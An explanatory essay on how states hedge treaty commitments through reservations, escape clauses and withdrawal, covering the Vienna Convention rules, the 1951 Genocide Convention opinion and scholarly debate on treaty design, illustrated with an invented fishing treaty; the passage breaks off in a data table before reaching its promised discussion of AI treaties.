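# Treaty reservations, opt-outs and escape clauses: why states hedge their commitments, and what this means for treaties on advanced AI

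## What does it mean for a state to hedge a treaty commitment?

A treaty is a written agreement between states, or between states and bodies such as the European Union, that binds them under international law. Many treaties also give a state some way to limit or end its commitment, such as excluding a clause when it joins, suspending an obligation during an emergency, or giving notice and leaving. Scholars call these provisions flexibility mechanisms. A state hedges its commitment when it relies on them to accept an obligation while keeping some protection in case the bargain goes wrong. Laurence Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements* (2013), compares them to insurance policies. How states use these mechanisms affects what any treaty can achieve, including the AI treaty they have already signed and the drafts of a stricter one.

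### How a treaty comes to bind a state

Negotiators first settle the text. At an international conference, they adopt it by consensus or, unless they agree on another rule, by the votes of two-thirds of the states present (United Nations, *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties*, 2003). Representatives then sign. For most multilateral treaties, meaning treaties among several states, signature alone does not bind a state to the main obligations. It signals that the government intends to join, and in the meantime the state must do nothing that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, its central aim.

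A state usually consents to a treaty's obligations by ratifying it. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) distinguishes between domestic and international ratification. A parliament may ratify a treaty at home, but its vote has no effect abroad until the government gives a signed document to the depositary, the state or organisation that keeps the treaty. The UN Secretary-General is the depositary for more than 550 treaties. Governments can use the time between signing and ratifying to win approval and pass the necessary laws, and there is generally no deadline. A state that never signed can often join in a single step, called accession, which has the same effect as ratification.

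A state becomes a party to a treaty once it has consented and the treaty is in force for it. Even a state that has ratified may have to wait, because a treaty enters into force only when enough states, or particular states, have joined. The founding terms of the International Jute Study Group required acceptance by members that together accounted for 60 per cent of the jute trade, and the figure for the equivalent body on copper was 80 per cent. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by particular states and has never entered into force.

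These rules appear near the end of the text, in the final clauses, along with those on reservations, amendment, disputes and withdrawal. A negotiator who wants to know how firmly a treaty binds its parties has to read these procedural-looking rules as closely as the obligations themselves.

### What states hedge against

The legal scholar Richard Bilder treated treaty-making as a problem of managing risk in *Managing the Risks of International Agreement* (1981). In Helfer's summary of the book, governments do not know which states will join an agreement, how the parties will behave later or what results it will bring. An international court may also interpret the text in a way that a party never wanted. Negotiation carries a risk too, because seeking a text that every state can accept weakens the terms towards what the most reluctant state will agree to.

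Ten states that fish the same sea might agree to limit their catch. The fish may then move to colder water. One state may cheat by under-reporting its catch. A tribunal may rule that the limit covers small coastal boats, which one government had meant to leave out. Or every state may comply and the stock may still not recover, in which case they will all have limited their catch for no benefit.

How well a treaty does depends on its depth, participation and durability, which the same ten states can illustrate. Depth is how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway. Suppose each state lands 100 tonnes a year but, because fuel prices are rising, would land only 90 next year without a treaty. A limit of 90 tonnes would change nothing, while a limit of 50 would make each state give up 40 tonnes. Participation is how many states become parties, and which ones.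 If eight of the ten join, participation is still not high if the other two own most of the boats. Durability is how long the treaty stays in force and the states that matter to it keep obeying it. A treaty that is still in force is not durable in this sense if the states with the big fleets have gone back to fishing as they please.

A government that wants the 50-tonne limit could restrict membership to states that already favour it, but fewer states would join. It could pay reluctant states or give them technical help. Or it could offer them a hedge, which is tempting to negotiators because it costs no money at signing.

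### The devices

Helfer sorts the devices by when in a treaty's life they operate and by whether a state can use them on its own. The table below simplifies his scheme.

| Stage | One state alone | The states together | Informal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining | Reservations, declarations, limits on the territory covered | Entry-into-force thresholds, separate protocols, phased obligations, provisional application | Statements of future intent, practice under unratified treaties |
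| In force | Escape clauses, self-judging exceptions | General exceptions, easier terms for developing countries, delegation to courts, amendment | Self-serving interpretation, withheld funds, non-compliance, unwritten side agreements |
| Ending | Withdrawal | Fixed terms, suspension, termination | Staying away from treaty activities, letting the treaty fall out of use |

A state joining a treaty may make a reservation, which excludes or changes the legal effect of a provision for that state, within limits set by the law of treaties. For example, it might accept a human rights treaty but not the clause that sends disputes to the International Court of Justice. A state can also use a declaration to explain how it interprets the text or to choose among options the treaty offers. The United Nations notes that states joining the 2000 protocol on children in armed conflict must declare the minimum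 age at which they will accept volunteers into their armed forces. Negotiators can also let states choose which parts of an agreement to accept. The 1980 convention on certain conventional weapons has several protocols, each on a different subject, and a state that joins must accept at least two. Under provisional application, a state starts to apply a treaty before completing its domestic procedures and can stop at any time unless the treaty provides otherwise.

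Once the treaty is in force, an escape clause lets a party temporarily suspend an obligation without breaking the agreement. The best-known example is Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty that preceded the World Trade Organization. Under it, a member could raise trade barriers again when unforeseen developments brought in imports that seriously injured its producers. Human rights treaties allow a similar suspension, called derogation, during public emergencies. A self-judging exception goes further by letting the state using it decide whether the conditions are met, such as an exemption for whatever a government considers necessary to its security. An opt-out lets a party refuse a particular rule, often a later one such as a new catch limit, and remain a member. The parties can also jointly amend the text or, as they did in GATT, give developing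 countries easier terms.

Withdrawal ends one state's membership and usually leaves the treaty in force for the others. Iceland left the international whaling convention in 1992 and rejoined ten years later. States can also agree on an end date from the start. The International Coffee Agreements ran for five to seven years, and members expected to renegotiate after that. The New START nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia had a ten-year term, which the two could extend by no more than five years.

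Fixed terms offer some evidence that governments choose their hedges with care instead of copying old clauses. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), Barbara Koremenos derived predictions from a formal model and tested them on a random sample of 146 treaties. States used fixed terms more when the future was less certain and when they were more averse to risk, and less when such terms were more burdensome. Two-thirds of the treaties had an end date, but the share ranged from nearly 80 per cent of economic agreements to 44 per cent of human rights agreements.

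States also swap one device for another, so a ban on reservations is weak evidence that a treaty is rigid. The International Labour Organization, the UN agency for labour standards, accepts no reservations to any of its nearly 200 conventions, but some of them allow a state to ratify only certain parts, or to exclude particular industries or types of worker. Helfer observes that these options adjust a state's obligations in much the same way as reservations do.

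Informal practices make the text an even poorer guide. A government can read a vague term in its own favour, stop paying for the treaty's institutions or quietly fail to comply. Under GATT, importing countries often persuaded exporting countries to limit their sales "voluntarily". These arrangements were often more common than use of Article XIX, the formal escape clause meant for the same problem. Some scholars count non-compliance itself as a safety valve, but that stretches the definition of a hedge considerably. A state that invokes an escape clause acts lawfully and usually in the open, so its partners can respond. If a state cheats in secret, its partners may keep meeting their own obligations for years before they find out.

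Edward Swaine criticizes this scheme in *IL/IR Symposium*, a comment on Helfer's chapter for the law blog Opinio Juris. He dislikes the word "escape" for a temporary suspension, since it suggests that the state does not plan to return. More seriously, he questions the line between devices that one state uses and those that all states use together, because states do not always act alone when they use the first kind, and a few members may control the second. A case that Helfer describes supports this doubt. In the mid-1990s the United States and the European Communities both withdrew from the old GATT and joined the new World Trade Organization. Withdrawal is formally the act of a single state, but these two large economies used it to change the terms for everyone else, leaving developing countries to accept a package of obligations that suited the two powers.

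### The dilemma before and after signing

A clause that gives a state a way out of a treaty commitment makes the state more willing to accept the commitment, but also more willing to abandon it later.

To use invented numbers for the fishing treaty, a government thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the treaty will work and bring it 10 million dollars, and a 20 per cent chance that it will fail and cost 50 million. The expected result is a loss of 2 million (8 million minus 10 million), so the government stays out. If a right to withdraw would cap the loss at 10 million, the expected result becomes a gain of 6 million (8 million minus 2 million), and the government joins. With its losses capped, it might even accept a lower catch limit. The case for generous exit rights is that more states join and they agree to do more.

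After the treaty enters into force, the right to withdraw also creates a risk for the government, because its neighbours hold it too. One of them may withdraw in a year when compliance is merely inconvenient, or use the threat of withdrawal to extract a concession. Suppose that the government must spend 6 million scrapping boats, and will earn back 10 million only if its main neighbour stays in. The spending makes sense only if the chance of the neighbour staying is above 60 per cent. Below that, a government that would have liked to cooperate keeps its boats, so the treaty can fail before any state withdraws.

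Helfer argues in *Terminating Treaties* (2012) that overly strict conditions on leaving a treaty may prevent agreement, or may lead to widespread violations if compliance becomes unexpectedly burdensome. An exit clause encourages a government in difficulty to act openly. Negotiators therefore look for conditions that a state in real difficulty can meet but that deter opportunists.

Swaine suspects that real negotiators are more partial than the neutral designer in this picture, who weighs the good of the whole treaty. They may start by considering whether their own country or its partners are likely to need the way out, and whether they care more about holding others to account or about avoiding being held to account themselves. He concedes that this is hard to prove. If he is right, the final clauses show which states expected to need a way out and which had the bargaining power to get one.

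### What happens when the treaty is silent

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 agreement on how treaties work, sets default rules for leaving a treaty. Under Article 54, a party may withdraw in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent after consultation. A state that ignores the treaty's withdrawal conditions and stops complying remains a party and may be in breach.

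Under Article 56, a state may not withdraw on its own from a treaty that has no withdrawal clause unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. In either case, the state must give at least twelve months' notice. Helfer traces this compromise wording to the International Law Commission, the UN body of legal experts that prepared the convention. Gerald Fitzmaurice proposed there in 1957 that treaties without such a clause should generally last until all the parties agreed to end them. Humphrey Waldock, who took up the question in 1963, preferred to list the kinds of treaty that states could and could not leave. He would have allowed withdrawal from alliances, most trade agreements and international organisations, but not from boundary settlements, peace treaties or disarmament treaties. The lists divided the commission, and the final text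 refers only to the parties' intention and the treaty's nature, which leaves the hard cases unresolved.

In 1997 North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, concluded that no party could leave. It reasoned that the drafters had omitted an exit clause deliberately, since they included one in the covenant's optional protocol, and that the rights belonged to the people living in the country, whatever government they had. The UN Secretary-General, relying on Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, said North Korea needed the consent of every other party, and Denmark, for one, refused. In 2000 North Korea submitted an overdue report to the committee, and it appears to have accepted that it was still a party. The episode settled only its legal status,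 not how it treated its citizens.

Some states have left international organisations whose founding treaties have no withdrawal clause, as Indonesia did when it left the United Nations in 1965. These states soon returned, accepted the fiction that they had only paused their participation, and paid part of their dues for the time they were away.

Article 62 covers a fundamental change of circumstances, and its conditions are narrow. The parties must not have foreseen the change. The old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations that remain. A state cannot use the article to escape a treaty that fixes a boundary, or if its own breach caused the change. It must also notify the other parties of its claim. In the fishing treaty, a government whose scientists had warned before signature that the stock might move north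 could hardly claim that the move was unforeseen, so it would have needed to ask for a clause covering that risk.

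## What may a state reserve, and what can the others do about it?

A reservation changes a bargain that other states have already made, so the law has to settle whether they must agree to the change. Until the Second World War, European governments generally held that a state could join with a reservation only if every party accepted it, openly or by silence, which gave each party a veto. Parisi and Ševčenko give an early example in *Treaty Reservations and the Economics of Article 21(1) of the Vienna Convention*: the Netherlands, as depositary of an 1899 convention on maritime warfare, rejected a reservation from Great Britain. Pellet and Müller point out in *Reservations to Human Rights Treaties* that unanimity did not keep the text intact, because a reservation that everyone accepted still changed the treaty.

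States in the Americas developed a looser system, set out in the Havana Convention of 1928. Under this Pan-American rule, a treaty applied as written between states that made no reservations. It applied in modified form between a reserving state and any state that accepted the reservation, and it did not apply between a reserving state and any state that refused it. One multilateral treaty could become a collection of slightly different two-state agreements.

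### The 1951 opinion on the Genocide Convention

The two systems came into conflict over the Genocide Convention, which the UN General Assembly adopted unanimously in December 1948 without a clause on reservations. By the end of 1950 eight states had proposed eighteen reservations, and all eight had reserved on Article IX, which allows a party to take a dispute about the convention to the International Court of Justice. Some states objected, and the UN Secretary-General had to know whether to count the reserving states towards the number needed for the convention to enter into force.

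At the General Assembly's request, the International Court of Justice considered disputed reservations in its *Advisory Opinion on Reservations to the Convention on Genocide* (1951). The court held, by seven votes to five, that a state could keep such a reservation and still be a party if the reservation was compatible with the convention's object and purpose. Otherwise, the state was not a party.

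The majority reasoned that the convention served a common humanitarian interest and did not trade advantages between states. Its drafters wanted as many members as possible, so they could hardly have meant one objection to a minor reservation to shut a state out. They had also settled the text by majority votes, and states that lost those votes might need reservations to join. But the drafters would not have sacrificed the convention's central aim to gain members. The court therefore rejected the claim that sovereignty allows a state to reserve whatever it likes. It also denied that international law had come to require every party to accept a reservation, since objections had been too rare in practice to create such a rule.

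The test's weak point was that the court left each party to apply it, so one government could treat the reserving state as a party while its neighbour did not. The majority admitted that this was a real disadvantage and that an article on reservations could have prevented it. Four of the dissenters wrote jointly that existing law required unanimous consent and that the new test would not give consistent results. They would rather lose a state than admit it over the objections of states that had accepted every obligation. Lawyers and governments still disagree about whether reservations help or harm cooperation.

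The International Law Commission, which the General Assembly had consulted at the same time, also favoured unanimity. Because the advice it received was contradictory, the Assembly told the Secretary-General in 1952 to circulate reservations and let each state draw its own conclusions. The commission abandoned unanimity in 1962, and the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties included the object-and-purpose test.

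Lawyers have struggled to define a treaty's object and purpose. Under the definition the International Law Commission later adopted, quoted by Pellet and Müller, a reservation is incompatible with them if it affects an essential element of the treaty, necessary to its general thrust, in a way that impairs the treaty's reason for existing. In 2006 the International Court of Justice held that Rwanda's reservation to Article IX of the Genocide Convention was compatible, because it excluded one method of settling disputes and left the duties concerning genocide untouched. Five judges added that a reservation to a procedural clause could still be incompatible with the object and purpose of some treaties. The point remains contested, and the University of Birmingham's *From Rwanda to Sudan* (2025) questions the view that the early reservations made Article IX permanently optional.

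### Articles 19 to 23, step by step

Article 19 of the Vienna Convention allows a state to make a reservation when it signs or joins a treaty, unless the treaty prohibits that reservation or permits only specified reservations that do not include it. Where neither applies, the reservation is still barred if it is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose.

Article 23 requires a state to put its reservation in writing and send it to the other states entitled to join. A state that made its reservation when signing a treaty it still has to ratify must normally confirm the reservation at ratification. The International Law Commission's *Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties* (2011), the product of 18 years' work on gaps in the Vienna rules, adds that a state cannot make a reservation after joining unless the treaty allows this or no other party opposes it.

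Article 20 governs the response. Another state ordinarily accepts a reservation by staying silent for twelve months after it receives notice, or until it joins the treaty itself, if that is later. Three kinds of treaty have different rules:

- If the treaty expressly authorises the reservation, nobody needs to accept it afterwards.
- If only a few states negotiated the treaty and each consented on the basis that all would apply the whole text, every party must accept.
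- If the treaty founds an international organisation, the organisation's competent body must accept.

A state can object to a reservation even if it passes the tests in Article 19. The treaty remains in force between the two states unless the objecting state definitely says otherwise. Under the International Law Commission's draft, an objection would have kept the treaty from applying between them unless the objector said otherwise. The Vienna conference reversed this presumption on a Soviet proposal, as Pellet and Müller recount in *Reservations to Treaties*. The change favours the reserving state, since an objector now has to take an extra and rather conspicuous step to refuse treaty relations.

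Article 21 sets out the legal effects of reservations and objections, which the example below illustrates. Under Article 22, a state may withdraw its reservation or its objection at any time unless the treaty provides otherwise.

These rules can also influence states that have not ratified the Vienna Convention. Edwards (1989) reports in *Reservations to Treaties* that the United States, which has not ratified it, had adjusted its practice to follow Articles 19 to 23.

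### One reservation, four states

Suppose the fishing treaty lets each party's inspectors board the other parties' boats. State A joins with a valid reservation that excludes boats under 20 metres. State B says nothing for twelve months. State C objects but leaves the treaty in force between itself and A. State D objects and declares that it will have no treaty relations with A.

| States | What applies between them |
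|---|---|
| A and B | The treaty, except that neither may board the other's boats under 20 metres |
| A and C | The treaty, except that the boarding clause does not cover boats under 20 metres |
| A and D | Nothing in the treaty |
| B, C and D among themselves | The whole treaty as written |

B accepted A's reservation and C objected to it, but they end up in almost the same position. Under Article 21(3), a simple objection means that the clause does not apply between the two states "to the extent of the reservation". A's reservation excludes small boats from the clause, so the clause does not cover small boats between A and C either. C wanted the right to board them, but it cannot gain that right by objecting, because A never agreed to it.

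The results can differ when a reservation rewrites a rule. Suppose A had instead insisted on 48 hours' notice before any boarding. A and B could board each other's boats after giving notice. A and C would have no agreed rule on boarding, because A accepted it only with notice and C never accepted that condition.

France and the United Kingdom argued over this in an arbitration decided in 1977. France had made reservations to Article 6 of the 1958 Continental Shelf Convention, which concerned the boundary between neighbouring states' areas of seabed, and the United Kingdom had objected. France argued that the article therefore did not apply between them at all, while the United Kingdom wanted it to apply as written. The tribunal instead held that Article 6 did not apply to the extent of the reservations. Edwards takes the decision as evidence that the Vienna Convention's rules on reservations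 had become customary law, because France was not a party to that convention and had voted against it at the conference.

Parisi and Ševčenko conclude from the case that objecting and accepting have the same effect in the end if the objector wants to keep the treaty in force. Pellet and Müller disagree, and they are clearly right on one point, which is that under Article 20(4)(c) A becomes a party only if at least one other contracting state accepts its reservation. In the example, B's silence brings A into the treaty. If B had also objected, A would have had no treaty relations with anyone, however mild the objections.

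UN practice blurs even this distinction. When Pakistan joined the convention against the financing of terrorism in June 2009 with reservations to three articles, the Secretary-General announced that the treaty would bind Pakistan from 17 July. As depositary, he takes no position on the effects of reservations, so he did not wait twelve months to see whether any state would accept them.

D's answer is the only one that changes much, but D loses a lot by it. A no longer owes D any catch limit under the treaty, and D's inspectors cannot board any of A's boats, even the large ones that A was willing to open to inspection. Few states want to give up that much to protest a reservation. A state that hopes to change A's mind does better to bargain before ratification, for instance by threatening its own reservation to a clause that A values.

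### Why reciprocity deters some reservations

Although these rules favour the reserving state, most treaties have few reservations. Parisi and Ševčenko cite John King Gamble, who found that in 1980, 85 per cent of multilateral treaties had no reservations and only 61 had more than three. They attribute the low numbers to Article 21(1), under which a state that excuses itself from a clause also releases its partners from that clause in their dealings with it.

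Their argument uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by defecting, but both are worse off if both defect than if both cooperate. In an invented example, two states gain 3 each if they ratify in full and 1 each if they both reserve. If only one could escape the clause, it would gain 4 and the other would get nothing. Whatever the other does, each state then does better by reserving (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both reserve and get 1 each. Article 21(1) removes the lopsided outcomes by making one state's reservation apply to both. That leaves a choice between 3 each and 1 each, so neither has a reason to reserve.

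The International Court of Justice applied similar logic in 1957 to declarations accepting its jurisdiction. France had excluded matters that it considered to be within its own national jurisdiction. When France sued Norway over the repayment of Norwegian loans, Norway invoked France's own exclusion in its defence, and the court held that it could not hear the case.

Gamble's count is weak support for the theory, because reservations would also be rare if many treaties prohibited them or asked for little that a state might want to avoid. Reciprocity also deters reservations only when both sides value the clause. Parisi and Ševčenko give extradition as a favourable case, because a state does not know in advance whether it will be requesting fugitives or handing them over. In the fishing treaty, A might have 500 small boats and B none. B would then gain nothing from being released from small-boat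 inspections, and A would give up nothing by releasing it.

Reciprocity does little to deter reservations to human rights treaties, because a government's main duties under them are to people under its authority. Parisi and Ševčenko observe that if the Taliban reserved a right to deny girls an education, the United States would gain nothing from having the same right. At least 23 of the first 100 parties to the UN convention on discrimination against women attached a total of 88 significant reservations. When some states criticised reservations by Islamic countries, others presented the criticism as a Western attack on Islam, and developing countries sided with the reserving states. Objecting therefore hurt the objector diplomatically and brought it no material benefit.

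Pellet and Müller accept that reciprocity does not release other states from their duties under a human rights treaty. European states objected to the United States' reservation on the death penalty, for example, but nobody thinks this freed them from their own duties under the same covenant. The reserving state still cannot demand that others perform a duty it has declined. Pellet and Müller deny that the limits of reciprocity justify separate rules for human rights treaties, since the same difficulty arises with treaties on the environment and some on disarmament. That is a fair defence of having one set of rules, but it also means that the lack of reciprocity as a deterrent is a wider problem than the human rights debate suggests.

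### What happens to an invalid reservation

Now suppose A joins the fishing treaty with an invalid reservation, one that exempts its whole fleet from the catch limits and so plainly defeats the treaty's purpose. The Vienna Convention does not specify the consequence. A might not be a party at all, in which case the limits would not bind it. Or the reservation might have no effect, leaving A bound by the limits, a solution lawyers call severability.

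The 1951 opinion pointed to exclusion, but human rights courts have chosen severability. The leading case began when a Swiss police board fined a woman named Belilos for joining an unauthorised demonstration. She complained that one municipal authority had charged, judged and fined her. Switzerland relied on a declaration, made when it ratified the European Convention on Human Rights, that the right to a fair trial guaranteed only ultimate control by the courts over such decisions. In 1988 the European Court of Human Rights held that the declaration was really a reservation, and that it was invalid because it was too general and lacked the required summary of the Swiss law concerned. The court then held Switzerland to the convention without the reservation, noting that Switzerland regarded itself as bound whether or not the declaration was valid.

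The UN Human Rights Committee adopted the same approach in 1994. In 1999 it agreed to consider a complaint by Rawle Kennedy, a death-row prisoner in Trinidad and Tobago, although the government had made a reservation barring complaints from prisoners sentenced to death.

The objection to severability is that a treaty can bind a state only with its consent, and a state that accepts a treaty with a reservation has not agreed to be bound without it. The United States, the United Kingdom and France all criticised the committee's position. The problem is most serious where a parliament approved the treaty only because of the reservation.

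Under the International Law Commission's Guide, an invalid reservation is void, even if another state accepts it. The reserving state is presumed to be a party to the treaty without the benefit of the reservation, unless it has expressed a contrary intention or one can otherwise be established. This rule gives some weight to the state's consent but puts the burden on that state to make clear that the reservation was a condition of joining.

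Swaine, in *The Oxford Guide to Treaties Symposium*, doubts that presuming a state to be bound without its invalid reservation will work unless there is a court or monitoring body. Other governments would have to judge whether the reservation defeats the treaty's purpose and how much it mattered to the state that made it. He sees some merit in a presumption that forces states to disclose their conditions. But the International Law Commission's Guide to Practice also lets the state announce at any time that it will not be bound without its reservation. A government could therefore declare its own reservation invalid when the treaty became inconvenient and leave it, perhaps with retroactive effect.

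Linderfalk (2024), in *Why Severability?*, offers a different defence of severability. He finds that courts have never properly explained their preference for it, and he rejects several of the reasons scholars have given. For example, the claim that the state's wish to join outweighed its wish to reserve assumes what it is supposed to show. He argues from good faith that a state joining a treaty commits itself to pursuing the treaty's object and purpose. Human rights treaties aim at a public order based on a common understanding of rights, and expelling a state for an invalid reservation would frustrate that aim. Excluding Switzerland from the European Convention, for instance, would have made it very hard for the country to remain in the Council of Europe.

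This explains why a court might prefer severability, but it does not fully answer the objection, because a government can sincerely support a treaty's aim and still refuse to join without a particular exception. The Guide's rebuttable presumption deals with that case more directly, but it creates the loophole that Swaine identified. Linderfalk does not claim that severability suits every treaty, since his argument depends on how far the treaty's purpose requires one common set of rules.

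State practice is moving slowly towards severability. McCall-Smith (2014), in *Severing Reservations*, found that a growing number of states used the language of severance when they objected to invalid reservations, and that Sweden did so regularly from 2001. Her evidence comes mainly from the core UN human rights treaties, so it is a poor guide to what governments would accept in a trade or arms agreement.

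### Writing a rule into the treaty

Negotiators can avoid much of this uncertainty by including a reservation clause. The simplest kind prohibits all reservations. Article 309 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea does so except where another article expressly permits one. Governments had traded concessions across many subjects, and a reservation would have let a state keep what it had gained while withdrawing what it had given. Delegates considered allowing reservations compatible with the convention's purpose, but had no agreed way to decide which ones qualified. According to an Australian delegation report, states would not give up the right to reserve until they were satisfied with the treaty's substance.

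When a treaty bans reservations, states may try to make them under another name. Article 310 of the same convention allows declarations, provided that they do not change the convention's legal effect. Gamble judged that about a dozen of 146 declarations might have broken this condition. Australia objected to a declaration by the Philippines as a disguised reservation. Under the International Law Commission's Guide, whether a statement is a reservation depends on the legal effect the state is trying to achieve, whatever the state calls it. If the treaty prohibits reservations, a statement is presumed not to be one unless it purports to exclude or modify an obligation.

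Other treaties permit reservations within limits. A clause can list the only provisions open to reservation, so the fishing treaty might allow reservations only to its boarding rules. It can also bar reservations to core provisions and allow them elsewhere, as the 1958 Continental Shelf Convention did by protecting its first three articles. The Chemical Weapons Convention has different reservation rules for its articles and its annexes. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a reservation must concern a particular provision, cover only a law already in force that conflicts with that provision, and briefly describe the law. These conditions gave the court in the Belilos case a more definite standard to apply than a general test of purpose.

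A treaty can also let its members decide together whether a reservation is allowed. The 1965 convention against racial discrimination treats a reservation as incompatible if at least two-thirds of the parties object. The 1961 convention on narcotic drugs allows some reservations unless at least one-third of the parties object, so opponents need less support to block them. Counting objections gives one answer for all parties, unlike the 1951 test, but a high threshold will block few reservations if most governments would rather stay silent than offend the reserving state.

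## Do reservations weaken treaties or let them ask for more?

Negotiators who make reservations easy to block assume that reservations do harm, as do most critics of the Vienna Convention's rules. These critics think the rules favour reserving states so heavily that they produce too many reservations and too few objections, and they want to clear up the ambiguities in a way that makes reserving harder. According to Opinio Juris' *Swaine on Treaty Reservations*, Edward Swaine's *Reserving*, a 2006 article in the Yale Journal of International Law, argues instead that the existing law plausibly serves the states that do not reserve, perhaps even more than it serves habitual reservers.

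### What non-reserving states gain

More states will join a treaty if they can exclude a clause they cannot accept. Even critics of reservations concede this, and officials in human rights bodies encourage undecided governments to consider one. Swaine uses the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, to show how a ban on reservations can keep states out. In his view, the statute's ban contributed to the United States' decision not to join, which deprived the court of a valuable member. He concedes that the American case may be exceptional, but suggests that reservations matter most to countries that divide the power to ratify. A US president needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and can sometimes win over senators who dislike one article by excluding it. It is hard to say whether this would have been enough for the Rome Statute, since a government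 may oppose a court for reasons that no single reservation would remove.

Swaine makes the bolder claim that reservations allow broader commitments. If every member has to accept the whole text, negotiators must soften or delete any rule that an important state will not accept. If that state can enter a reservation instead, the demanding rule can stay and bind the others.

He adds that reservations provide information, a benefit that earlier writers had often ignored. A government that enters a reservation discloses at least one term of the treaty that it cannot meet. Its partners may not learn why, or how strongly it feels, but they might otherwise have had no practical way of discovering the problem. This benefit also depends on a demanding text, because a treaty that merely describes what everyone already does will prompt no reservations. In the fishing treaty, a state that excludes its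 small boats from inspection shows its neighbours where compliance will be difficult. They can then ask for landing records from its small harbours before they scrap any of their own boats.

When a state makes no reservations, its intentions are harder to interpret. The government may have read the text and expect to comply, or it may have no intention of complying and see no point in stating exceptions.

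Swaine also defends the ambiguities that other lawyers want to remove. The law leaves the effect of many reservations and objections unsettled, so a state that has made no reservation can withhold judgment on whether another state's reservation is acceptable. In Swaine's view, this gives it back some control over its risks. That seems an advantage for a government with no immediate stake in the clause, but it is less useful to a fisheries inspector who has to know today whether he or she may board a particular boat.

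Negotiators do not have to permit every reservation. Swaine points to the Convention on Cybercrime as a middle course, because it allows reservations to only some of its provisions.

### Ten states, with and without reservations

Suppose the ten fishing states all catch the same amount, and let one point be 1 per cent of a state's usual catch. The draft treaty requires each party to cut its catch by 20 points and prohibits reservations. Six states join, for a total cut of 120 points. Three others would accept a cut of at most 10 points, and the tenth will not join on any terms.

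If the treaty instead permits a reservation that halves the cut, those three states join and add 30 points, bringing the total to 150. But the first six can now use the reservation too. Each one that does lowers the total by 10 points, so if three do, the total returns to 120.

| Terms of the treaty | Who cuts what | Total cut |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points, no reservations | Six states cut 20 | 120 |
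| 10 points, no reservations | Nine states cut 10 | 90 |
| 20 points, and only the newcomers reserve | Six cut 20, three cut 10 | 150 |
| 20 points, and three of the first six also reserve | Three cut 20, six cut 10 | 120 |
| 20 points, and all of the first six also reserve | Nine cut 10 | 90 |

Whether reservations help therefore depends on how many of the reserving states would have joined in full without them, and on what the negotiators would have done otherwise. Allowing reservations can gain 30 points or lose 30 compared with a strict treaty among six states. It cannot do worse than a treaty weakened to 10 points so that nine states will join, because the total is still 90 even if every member reserves. Swaine's argument is strongest where negotiators would otherwise weaken the text for everybody.

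The size of the permitted reservation also matters. Each newcomer adds the reduced cut it agrees to, while each full member that reserves subtracts the difference between the full cut and the reduced one. If the reservation let states cut only 5 points, the three newcomers would add 15 points in total, and one of the original six members reserving would cancel that gain. If it required a cut of 15 points and the three outsiders still joined, they would add 45. Even if all six original members then reserved, the total would be 135, still more than the strict treaty achieves. Negotiators who want the extra members should therefore try to find the smallest reservation that will bring them in.

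To illustrate Swaine's claim about broader commitments, suppose four of the original six states would accept a cut of 30 points if the text required it, while the other two would stop at 20. Only those four would join a 30-point treaty without reservations, and the total cut would be 120 points, no more than before. If the treaty sets 30 points but allows reservations down to 20 or 10, the total could reach 190 (four states at 30, two at 20 and three newcomers at 10). This assumes the first four are willing to cut three times as much as the newcomers, and they may not be. If two of them cut only 10 points, like the newcomers, the total would fall to 150.

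The example's least realistic assumption is that every state catches the same amount. If one of the three newcomers caught three times as much as any other state, its 10 per cent cut would be worth 30 points and the total in the favourable case would be 170. Negotiators might reasonably accept several unnecessary reservations to gain one such member.

Nobody can observe the crucial number, which is how many states would have joined in full anyway. A government that has made a reservation has little reason to admit that it would have accepted the whole text.

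### Helfer on reservations and other ways of managing risk

Laurence Helfer agreed, in a comment under the Opinio Juris post, that Swaine's article was an important contribution to the study of treaty design. His response in the same volume of the journal, *Not Fully Committed?* (2006), treated reservations as part of the wider problem of risk. He also noted that labour, environmental and arms control treaties tend to give their members flexibility by other means. This limits Swaine's argument. Reservations may well attract members, but a different device, such as the partial ratification that some labour conventions allow, may attract the same ones.

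Helfer developed the comparison in his 2013 chapter, where he follows Richard Bilder in describing a trade-off between general and specific protection. If a treaty is short-term, narrow in scope or easy to leave, its members have less need for protection against particular clauses. For example, a fishing state that fears a general collapse in prices might be content with a right to withdraw after a year. If it worries only about how one clause would affect its small boats, withdrawal is a clumsy remedy, since it would have to give up the whole treaty to escape that clause.

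The devices also differ in timing. States normally make reservations when they join a treaty, so a reservation can deal with a conflict the government already knows about, such as a law it does not want to change. It cannot cover a war or a sudden fall in the fish stock five years later, for which the state needs an escape clause or a way out.

Helfer notes that devices one state uses alone typically reduce uncertainty only for that state, while collective devices generally reduce risk for every party. This is in some tension with Swaine's claim that non-reserving states benefit. When state A excludes its small boats from inspection, the exclusion protects A. State B gains A's membership and learns something about A's difficulties, but this helps B only if it wanted A in the treaty and can act on what it has learned. An exemption for all small boats would protect B directly, but it would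 also cover eight other fleets that may not have needed it.

Reservations are less likely than most hedging devices to discourage a state's partners from investing in compliance, because the exception is public from the day the state joins. B can read A's reservation before deciding how many boats to scrap. The problem remains when B joins early, because later members will make their reservations after B has invested.

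Neither scholar could establish by argument alone how often reservations bring in reluctant states and how often they let willing states do less. In a 2013 comment, Swaine asked for more case studies of how negotiators describe and choose among these devices. Most research since 2006 has instead counted reservations, largely in human rights treaties.

### Which treaties attract reservations

The broadest comparison is Koremenos and Hong's *Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy*, a working paper on a random sample of 234 agreements. The "dummy" is a statistical variable that marks whether an agreement concerns human rights. Koremenos and Hong wanted to know why human rights agreements have so many more reservations than others, and whether this is because governments do not take these agreements seriously.

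| Subject | Agreements in the sample | With at least one reservation | With a distribution problem | With a coordination problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 103 | 1% | 18% | 30% |
| Environment | 43 | 2% | 19% | 14% |
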